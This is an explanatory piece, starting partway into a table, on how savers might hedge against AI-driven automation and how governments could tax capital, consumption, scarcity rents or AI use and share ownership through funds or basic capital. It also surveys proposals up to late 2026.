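| AI company shares | Largest gains, if the company keeps its profits | Largest fall | Large fall if most profits are far off | Most obvious target |
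| Land | Gains where land is scarce | Falls near cancelled projects | Fall unless rents keep up | Cannot leave the country |
| Housing | Still provides shelter, price uncertain | Falls where jobs disappear | Fewer buyers can borrow | Cannot leave the country |
| Long-term government bonds | Payments stay fixed | Usually gain as rates fall | Large fall | Inflation can act as a tax |
| Cash | No share of the growth | Keeps its value | Earns more interest | Inflation can act as a tax |

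AI shares are the most direct hedge, but the developers of a technology often fail to keep most of what it earns. Trammell and Patel point out that most of the growth from railways went to people who bought and sold goods, not to the railways' owners. A broad fund is more likely to include the eventual winners, but it gives no exposure to a private company until that company goes public or a listed company buys a stake in it.

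A broad fund offers limited protection from an AI bust because AI companies make up so much of the market. By October 2025 the International Monetary Fund and the Bank of England were among those warning that share valuations were approaching levels last seen in the dotcom boom (Thornhill, 2025, *AI's double bubble trouble*). Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, put capital spending by the five largest American technology firms at $380 billion in 2025, with a forecast of roughly twice that for 2026. They conclude that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match this spending. Lending to such a firm is therefore riskier than lending to the government.

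A bust in AI shares need not hurt a worker who had bought them as insurance, if it meant that automation had stalled and wages were safe. But it could also cause a recession, and the worker might then lose both their job and their savings.

Chow and colleagues think the price of land could "skyrocket" if AI replaced labour but could not replace land, though higher interest rates would push the price down. If rents doubled while interest rates quadrupled, land would lose half its value. Owning a home protects a family from rising rents whatever happens to its price, but a mortgage puts the family at risk because the payments continue after wages stop.

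Spreading investments across countries reduces the damage any one government can do. Trammell and Patel suggest favouring capital that can move if a shock or tax hits the country where it is, which rules out houses and land. Moving capital abroad doesn't protect it if many governments tax AI profits at once, and foreign shareholders have no vote in the country that taxes them.

### Taking large risks to get ahead

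Trammell and Patel offer bolder advice to people who want a significant share of the world's future wealth. They recommend accumulating capital as early as possible, joining or starting private AI companies, and taking unusually large risks. They add that "you will probably go bust, but it is your only hope of catching up". They say anyone who succeeds should then save almost everything and stop their heirs from spending it.

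Someone with $50,000 is unlikely to turn it into $600,000 through risky investments. If every bet is fair, their chance is at most one in twelve, however they bet. If the investments double the money on average, the limit is one in six. Most people who tried would lose savings that they might badly need if their wages disappeared.

Trammell and Patel also address the advice to people who care about their place in the wealth distribution rather than how much they can buy. Someone who wants only a comfortable life and, like Zvi, would not mind others owning galaxies has much less reason to gamble, especially if governments redistribute generously.

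Winning the gamble is also worthless if nobody honours property claims, as *On Owning Galaxies* warns. Winning therefore helps mainly if enormous fortunes are protected but people without capital are left badly off. Scott Alexander considers that combination unlikely. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he describes rule by a few oligarchs as a "tiny shoreline" between annihilation and abundance for everyone. Even if he is right about the final outcome, the years before it could be hard for people without savings.

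### The "permanent underclass"

In 2025 and 2026, people in the technology industry began to warn each other that they had only a few years left to escape a "permanent underclass". The New Yorker described the idea as partly an online joke and partly a sincere fear. The idea is that people with capital would buy computing power to do work they once had to hire others for, and everyone else would be stuck in the underclass.

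City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* explains that "underclass" once referred in American politics to people who lived on welfare although they could work, and that many experts blamed their position on both culture and policy. In the new sense, the underclass would be people who were poor because nobody needed their work.

Sun (2026) reports in *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* that most people she knows in the AI industry think the median person is in serious trouble. In an interview published by Zershaaneh Qureshi, Sun says that almost none of the AI researchers she asked knew what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old. Some were building AI partly to secure their own future. Their knowledge of the technology does not make them good judges of how wages, taxes or elections will respond to it.

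Critics find the panic self-absorbed. Alexander argues that it preys on anxious, well-off people who fear missing out on vast fortunes, while people who are already poor worry little about whether their poverty will be permanent. Moneywise's *Viral social media post sparks debate* covers an argument over whether someone earning $500,000 a year in San Francisco could belong to the underclass. But the danger to people with much less money is no less real because the people worrying about it are wealthy.

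The more substantial dispute is over whether people who fall behind could ever catch up. The software writer swyx accepts that AI will widen the gap between workers, but thinks it also gives people new ways to move up. That is plausible while skill with AI tools still earns money. Under full automation that skill would earn nothing, and, as Trammell and Patel argue, people without capital could hardly ever catch up unless governments redistributed wealth. Better Than Random's *Let them eat Nvidia chips* predicts that voters or rebels would force redistribution long before then, since populists already win elections in countries that are richer than ever. Forced redistribution is more likely if automation is slow enough for people to organise while employers and armies still need them.

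## Taxing capital and sharing its ownership

Government payments could help most households far more than their own savings could, but automation would erode the taxes that fund those payments. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) report in *The future of tax policy* that about three-quarters of American federal revenue comes from labour. Payroll taxes bring in 36 per cent of revenue and personal income taxes 49 per cent, and only about a fifth of personal income tax revenue comes from business and investment income. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, personal income taxes and social security contributions each provide about a quarter of tax revenue, according to *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation*, a column from the American technology think tank ITIF.

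Higher taxes on wages would not solve the problem for long. In a companion paper, *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood show that the most a government can collect from wages, as a fraction of output, is

*h / (1 + εh)*

where *h* is labour's share of income and *ε* measures how much less people work when taxes reduce their take-home pay. Suppose *ε* is 0.5. If labour receives 60 per cent of income, the maximum is 46 per cent of output, but if labour receives 10 per cent, it is less than 10. All American taxes together now come to about 25 per cent of output. Wage taxes alone could not raise that much once labour's share fell below about 29 per cent.

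ITIF thinks automation is unlikely to shrink tax revenue. In its model, revenue falls from one year to the next only if labour's share drops from 57 to 52 per cent in that time. For revenue to keep falling for ten years, labour's share would have to drop to about 21 per cent, which ITIF considers too extreme to plan for. This is a fair reason not to act hastily, but the model compares revenue with the previous year's, not with what a government would need if many people lost their jobs. Under full automation, labour's share could also fall well below 21 per cent.

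### Consumption and scarcity rents

Korinek and Lockwood divide the transition into two stages. In the first, machines do most of the work, but people own the machines and spend much of the income. They would then move most taxation to consumption. Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

Their main reason is that a steady consumption tax does not penalise saving. Suppose someone has $100 that can earn 10 per cent a year:

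| Tax | Goods they can buy now | Goods they can buy after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $1,745 |
| 25 per cent on purchases | $80 | $1,396 |
| Half of each year's investment income | $100 | $432 |

The tax on purchases cuts what the saver can buy by a fifth, whether they spend at once or wait. The tax on investment income cuts it by three-quarters if they wait, but has no effect if they spend at once.

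A permanent 25 per cent tax on purchases therefore works like a 20 per cent tax on wages and existing wealth. Without wages, only the tax on existing wealth remains, and nobody can avoid it by working less. In theory, a government could set a very high rate and share the revenue equally. Suppose two households own capital that lets them consume 90 and 10. A 100 per cent tax on purchases would change this to 70 and 30, and a 900 per cent tax to 54 and 46.

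In practice, people would evade a consumption tax, or avoid it by making more things at home. People in the United States consume about two-thirds of income, so a consumption tax of 37.5 per cent could raise the country's present revenue. If owners reinvested so much that consumption fell to 30 per cent of income, raising the same revenue would require a rate of 83 per cent. Korinek and Lockwood find that if evasion keeps the rate too low, a tax on ordinary capital income becomes worthwhile, even though it discourages saving.

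Sales taxes usually take a larger fraction of poor people's income, since poor people save less. A government could correct this with equal payments to everyone, or by taxing each person's total spending (their income minus their savings) at rates that rise with the amount spent. But neither correction would do much to spread ownership. Trammell and Patel point out that under a flat consumption tax with equal payments, capital would still end up completely concentrated. The owners who spend least would pay the least tax, and their fortunes would grow fastest.

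Scarcity rents are the other tax base Korinek and Lockwood recommend for this stage, because taxing them doesn't reduce the supply of anything. Besides land, they suggest taxing the rents from radio frequencies, satellite orbits, rare earth deposits and datasets that nobody can replicate, as well as monopoly profits. Such rents are hard to measure. For example, the price of a farm includes the value of its irrigation system, and a huge profit may be the reward for the kind of investment that usually fails.

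A tax on natural resources also cannot raise more than those resources earn. If an acre of land earns $100 a year and the tax is $110, nobody will want to own it. Trammell and Patel put natural resources' share of income at no more than 5 per cent today, which is a fifth of what American governments collect. The limit would be higher if it included urban land, and it would rise if resources became scarcer.

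Even 5 per cent of national income could prevent poverty in a much richer economy. If output per person rose tenfold and natural resources still earned 5 per cent of income, taxing all of those earnings and sharing the revenue equally would give everyone half of today's average income. This would do little to reduce inequality, however, if a few owners received the other 95 per cent.

### Harvesting the capital of AI systems

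In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, even consumption taxes fail, because AI systems produce nearly everything and use most of it to build more data centres, power stations and robots. Consumption taxes could also fail if a few people owned the AI industry and did not want to consume more. Governments would then have to tax the capital itself. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing capital to harvesting a growing tree, since whatever people take now cannot grow.

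In their model, an AI entity owns all the capital and people live entirely on the tax. Each year the capital grows by a factor *G*, after the entity's spending on its own goals, and the government takes a fixed fraction of the enlarged stock. The best fraction for people is

*1 − β*

where *β* is the weight they give to their wellbeing next year relative to this year. If *β* is 0.96, the government should take 4 per cent. Suppose the stock starts at 100 and *G* is 1.2:

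| Fraction taken each year | People's income in the first year | Yearly growth of the capital | People's income 30 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1.2 | 18.8 per cent | 211 |
| 4 per cent | 4.8 | 15.2 per cent | 335 |
| 11 per cent | 13.2 | 6.8 per cent | 95 |
| 20 per cent | 24 | −4 per cent | 7 |

A tax of 4 per cent of the stock takes almost a quarter of the year's growth. A tax of 1 per cent would eventually give people more, but only after about 45 years, which is too long for people who discount the future at this rate.

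The growth rate does not appear in the formula because it has two opposite effects. Faster growth makes waiting more rewarding, but it also makes people so rich later that they have less need of the extra income. In the simplest version of the model, the effects cancel out. In the general version, the best fraction is

*1 − βᵐGᵐ⁻¹*

where *m* again measures people's willingness to postpone spending. If *m* is 0.5 instead of 1, the best fraction in the example rises from 4 to about 11 per cent. Since economists disagree about *m*, the model gives a range and not a precise rate. The choice of *β* is also partly ethical. In the simple version, a government that gave future generations almost the same weight as the present one would take almost nothing.

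The model assumes that the AI entity pays the tax, which may be optimistic if it controls all the capital. Korinek and Lockwood suggest building on the corporate income tax, since it already applies to legal entities that are not people. That tax would need major changes, because companies can deduct depreciation and interest, which roughly exempts the ordinary return on capital.

### Taxes and payments compared

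Taxes raise money, while public funds, cash payments and shared ownership distribute it, so governments would probably combine several of these:

| Measure | Base | Effect on incentives | Reach under full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital income tax | Profits, interest and dividends | Discourages saving and local investment | Nearly all income, if governments can collect it |
| Wealth tax | Value of what people own | Discourages saving and local investment | Includes fortunes that pay out no income |
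| Inheritance tax | Wealth left to heirs | Probably discourages saving less | Large fortunes, once a generation |
| Land and resource tax | Scarcity rents | Almost none, if measured correctly | About 5 per cent of income today |
| Consumption tax | Spending | Little effect on saving | Misses reinvested income |
| Compute or robot tax | Productive machines | Discourages automation | Large, if the machines cannot leave |
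| Token tax | Use of AI models | Mild if only final users pay | Shrinks if AI software's share of income falls |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Assets the state owns | Depends on whether the state buys or seizes them | Grows with the assets |
| Windfall clause | Exceptional profits | Small | Only companies that have promised to share |
| Universal basic income | Needs a separate tax | Depends on the tax | Equal cash for everyone |
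| Universal basic capital | Shares in productive assets | Depends on how the state obtains them | Equal stakes that grow with capital |

A wealth tax and a capital income tax can have very different effects. A yearly wealth tax of 4 per cent takes 80 per cent of the income from an asset that earns 5 per cent, but only 20 per cent of the income from one that earns 20 per cent. Unless its rates are progressive, a wealth tax is much harder on small savers with poor returns than on rich investors with good ones.

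Trammell and Patel favour taxing large inheritances and subsidising small ones. About half of what people leave to their heirs is money they would have spent had they lived as long as they had planned for, so taxing it should reduce saving by less than other capital taxes do. They also suggest making rich people spend a minimum fraction of their wealth each year, as American foundations must. Without other redistribution, governments might also need to cap spending by poorer people, to stop them using up the only assets they and their heirs would ever have.

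A windfall clause is a company's voluntary promise to share its profits if they become enormous. For example, a company might promise to give away half of any yearly profit above a trillion dollars. The promise costs nothing today, but if the profit ever came, the company would have a very strong incentive to avoid paying.

Taxes on machines are harder to defend while people still direct investment. Suppose a firm can do a job with $100 of AI or $105 of other inputs. A 10 per cent tax raises the price of the AI to $110, so the firm chooses the other inputs, the economy wastes $5 and the government collects nothing. Korinek and Lockwood would instead tax AI and robot services when households buy them, and exempt businesses. They note an argument by Korinek and Stiglitz that taxing robots earlier could push inventors towards tools that make workers more productive, though this would stop helping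 once labour had lost most of its value.

### Sharing the income from compute and robots

Growiec and colleagues compare these policies in a model where nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of compute and robots, and almost none to the owners of AI software. A token tax would reduce inequality at first, but its base would then shrink as a share of the economy. They conclude that only policies targeting the ownership of physical capital, including compute and robots, or the income from it would keep inequality down. They prefer universal basic capital and a universal basic income funded by capital taxes.

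In theory, taxing capital and sharing its ownership can give identical results. Suppose capital earns an average of 100 per household, but one household receives 2,000 and another nothing. If the government taxes capital income at 50 per cent and shares the money equally, they end up with 1,050 and 50. If it instead puts half of all capital into equal stakes for everyone, the result is the same. If capital income then grows tenfold, each stake pays 500 without any further decision. A cash payment also rises to 500 if the law ties it to capital income, but a payment fixed at 50 would be small by comparison.

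Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell or accumulate the stakes, because ownership would otherwise concentrate again. They also suspect that capital owners would hide income from the tax and lobby for the cash payment to grow more slowly than profits. Universal basic capital would avoid some of that conflict, but the state would first have to buy or take the shares.

A government can redistribute only a limited amount by buying shares. A fund that spent a trillion dollars on shares and earned 10 per cent a year could pay each American about $300 a year. It would earn much more only if AI proved more profitable than investors had expected. Korinek and Lockwood therefore regard such funds as insurance that pays little if AI stalls and much more if it transforms the economy.

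Growiec and colleagues report that basic income experiments have generally found better wellbeing and only limited reductions in work, though no country has adopted a basic income permanently. Under full automation, a reduction in work would matter little.

### The case against taxing capital

Albrecht argues that the burden of a tax on capital would end up falling on workers. Suppose savers insist on earning 4 per cent after tax. If a government takes half of capital income, investments must earn 8 per cent before tax, so people save less until capital is scarce enough to earn that much. Owners still get 4 per cent, while workers have fewer tools and lower wages. If machines can easily replace workers, the stock of capital shrinks even more. A worldwide tax would have the same effect, because savers could spend their money instead of moving it abroad.

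This argument is strong while wages still matter, but much weaker once there are hardly any wages to reduce. The tax would still slow growth, however. If capital earned 20 per cent and growth equalled the after-tax return minus 4 points, a 50 per cent tax would cut growth from 16 to 6 per cent a year. After twenty years, the economy would be 3 times its original size instead of 19 times. Trammell and Patel accept that capital taxes would be far more damaging than they are today, but still support them.

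A household with no wages or capital would rather be supported by a capital tax, even if the economy grew more slowly, than receive nothing. But a consumption tax could support that household while slowing growth less. The best reason to tax capital is therefore to spread ownership, and some political power with it, more than to raise money.

Michel has three objections to a compute tax. Firms would pass it on at each stage of production, so its burden would vary arbitrarily between products. Owners could move their computing abroad. And the tax base is too small, since even a 100 per cent tax on next year's AI spending, $1.4 trillion in one optimistic forecast, would not cover the federal deficit. The last objection holds today, but under full automation compute could earn a large share of national income.

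He also argues that America already taxes exceptional profits, at up to about 40 per cent when the corporate tax is combined with the tax on dividends and capital gains. However, shareholders pay the second tax only when they receive dividends or sell their shares. A growing company may also pay little corporate tax, because it can deduct the whole cost of new equipment at once. Owners who reinvest everything would therefore pay the least, and in Trammell and Patel's account they end up with most of the wealth.

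ITIF adds that taxes on AI use would hurt small firms most, since large technology companies can absorb the cost. It compares a compute tax to taxing tractors during the agricultural revolution, and Korinek and Lockwood make nearly the same comparison with steel in the industrial revolution. They and the critics largely agree that governments should not tax business investment in AI now, but disagree about how seriously to prepare for a time when there is little else to tax.

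### Capital flight

A data centre cannot move, but its owner can build the next one elsewhere. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. The investor leaves the existing capital where it is and reinvests all returns from both countries in the one with the lower tax. If each country starts with 100 and the return is 5 per cent, the lower-tax country has twice as much capital as the other after about eight years. At 20 per cent, this takes a little over two years. At 100 per cent, the investor has 200 to reinvest after one year, which brings the capital in the lower-tax country to 300, compared with 100 in the other.

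Capital would leave a high-tax country even faster if machines wore out or became obsolete quickly, because the stock there would shrink. Firms would also no longer have to stay near skilled workers. Trammell and Patel add that machines might operate in international waters or in space, where no country collects taxes.

The obvious remedy is an agreement among countries to tax capital at similar rates. Today's tax havens are small, so other countries can easily put pressure on them. In a fully automated economy, a haven that attracted most new investment might soon outgrow other countries and become strong enough to ignore their pressure. Trammell and Patel hope that AI could help by detecting cheating and making threats of punishment more credible, though they call this hope tenuous.

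Another remedy is to tax something that cannot leave. *Token Taxes*, by Irwin, Wu and Barez, proposes a charge on AI use at the point of sale, based on where the customer is, not where the model runs. It would therefore also raise money in countries with no AI companies of their own. Growiec and colleagues mention a similar idea for universal basic capital, under which each company would contribute according to its sales in the country. Both ideas depend on customers having money to spend, so they would fail in Korinek and Lockwood's second stage.

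Governments could also charge companies before they build robots or add compute. Growiec and colleagues describe a plan by Larsen and others in which countries agree to cap the total number of robots and amount of compute, confine them to special zones and auction permits. The revenue would go to everyone as a "Citizen's Dividend". Companies would find it hard to avoid a payment due before construction, but any powerful country that stayed out of the agreement could attract the industry.

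### Proposals up to late 2026

No country has yet enacted a large scheme to share the gains from AI. The most ambitious American bill is Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June 2026, which would require the largest AI companies to give half their stock to a public fund. According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a release from his Senate office, the fund would be worth about $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. These payments would take 5 per cent of the fund's value each year, so the fund would have to sell shares if the companies kept reinvesting their profits instead of paying dividends.

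In theory, an unexpected one-time tax on existing wealth is efficient, because nobody can respond by saving less. But Korinek and Lockwood think it is impractical, partly because it resembles expropriation and a government cannot credibly promise never to repeat it. Sanders's tax would also not be strictly one-time, because the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* extends it to shares that companies issue later, including those they give to employees. This would make it much more expensive for companies to fund new data centres by selling shares.

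The bill would give a seven-member commission voting rights and seats on company boards. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) warns that companies or their shareholders might challenge the law as unconstitutional. A separate proposal, the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, would tax AI. According to a hostile blog post, Mark's *Democrats want special tax (slush fund) on AI companies* (2026), its backers include Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs.

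President Trump has discussed voluntary stakes instead. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2 per cent of a company worth $3 trillion would be worth $60 billion, a one-off sum of less than $200 per American. It adds that the government would gain financially from helping these companies grow. Sanders's commission would have the same conflict of interest, since the public's dividend would depend on the share prices of the companies the commission was supposed to restrain.

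Trump signed an executive order in February 2025 calling for an American sovereign wealth fund, as American Action Forum notes, but by July 2026 the Congressional Research Service had found no published details of any AI stakes. One reported idea is to put AI shares into "Trump Accounts", investment accounts for children, according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*. That would be close to universal basic capital. The government already owns about $27 billion of stakes in other companies. Fortune (2026) reports that these stakes get less supervision than the 2008 bank rescues, which a special inspector general and a congressional panel oversaw.

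Britain already has a £500 million sovereign AI fund, but it is meant to support British start-ups and reduce dependence on foreign AI. The fund comes to roughly £7 per resident, so even very high returns would not replace anyone's wages.

AI companies have made their own proposals. In April 2026 OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund, partly financed by AI companies, and higher taxes on capital gains, corporate income and perhaps automated labour, as Fortune (2026) reported. In June Anthropic set out responses for unemployment of 5 per cent, 10 per cent and an "unprecedented" level. For the highest level, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* mentions basic income, sovereign wealth funds and shared equity, though Anthropic says it is less certain about the right answers there.

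These proposals do not commit the companies to pay anything. Waiting for unprecedented unemployment could also make redistribution harder. By then a fund would probably have to pay far more for shares in AI companies, and workers would have lost much of their power to demand part of the gains.

### Cash or ownership

Whether people receive cash or capital matters most if a later government wants to stop paying. A government can end a cash payment by repealing one law, or let inflation erode it by doing nothing. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its large oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for it, and the state's supreme court upheld his decision. Politicians had to approve the payment each year, and residents had no shares in the fund to defend. Still, the dividend has lasted for more than forty years in a state where voters can punish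 politicians who cut it.

Shares in people's own names are harder for a government to take away, because the owners have a legal claim they can bring to court and the loss is more obvious. But these shares are still not safe. In 2008 Argentina's government took over the country's private pension accounts, although workers had built them up in their own names. A government could also leave the shares alone and tax away the dividends.

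Universal basic capital would give weaker protection than ordinary shares if people could not sell their stakes. Someone who feared confiscation could not turn the stake into cash or move it abroad, and if one public fund held everyone's stakes, a government could take control of them all. If people could sell, however, some would do so when short of money, and ownership would gradually pass to patient savers. A possible compromise is to forbid sales but let people choose among several independent funds that also hold foreign assets. A hostile government would then have to take over several funds, and would have trouble seizing their foreign assets.
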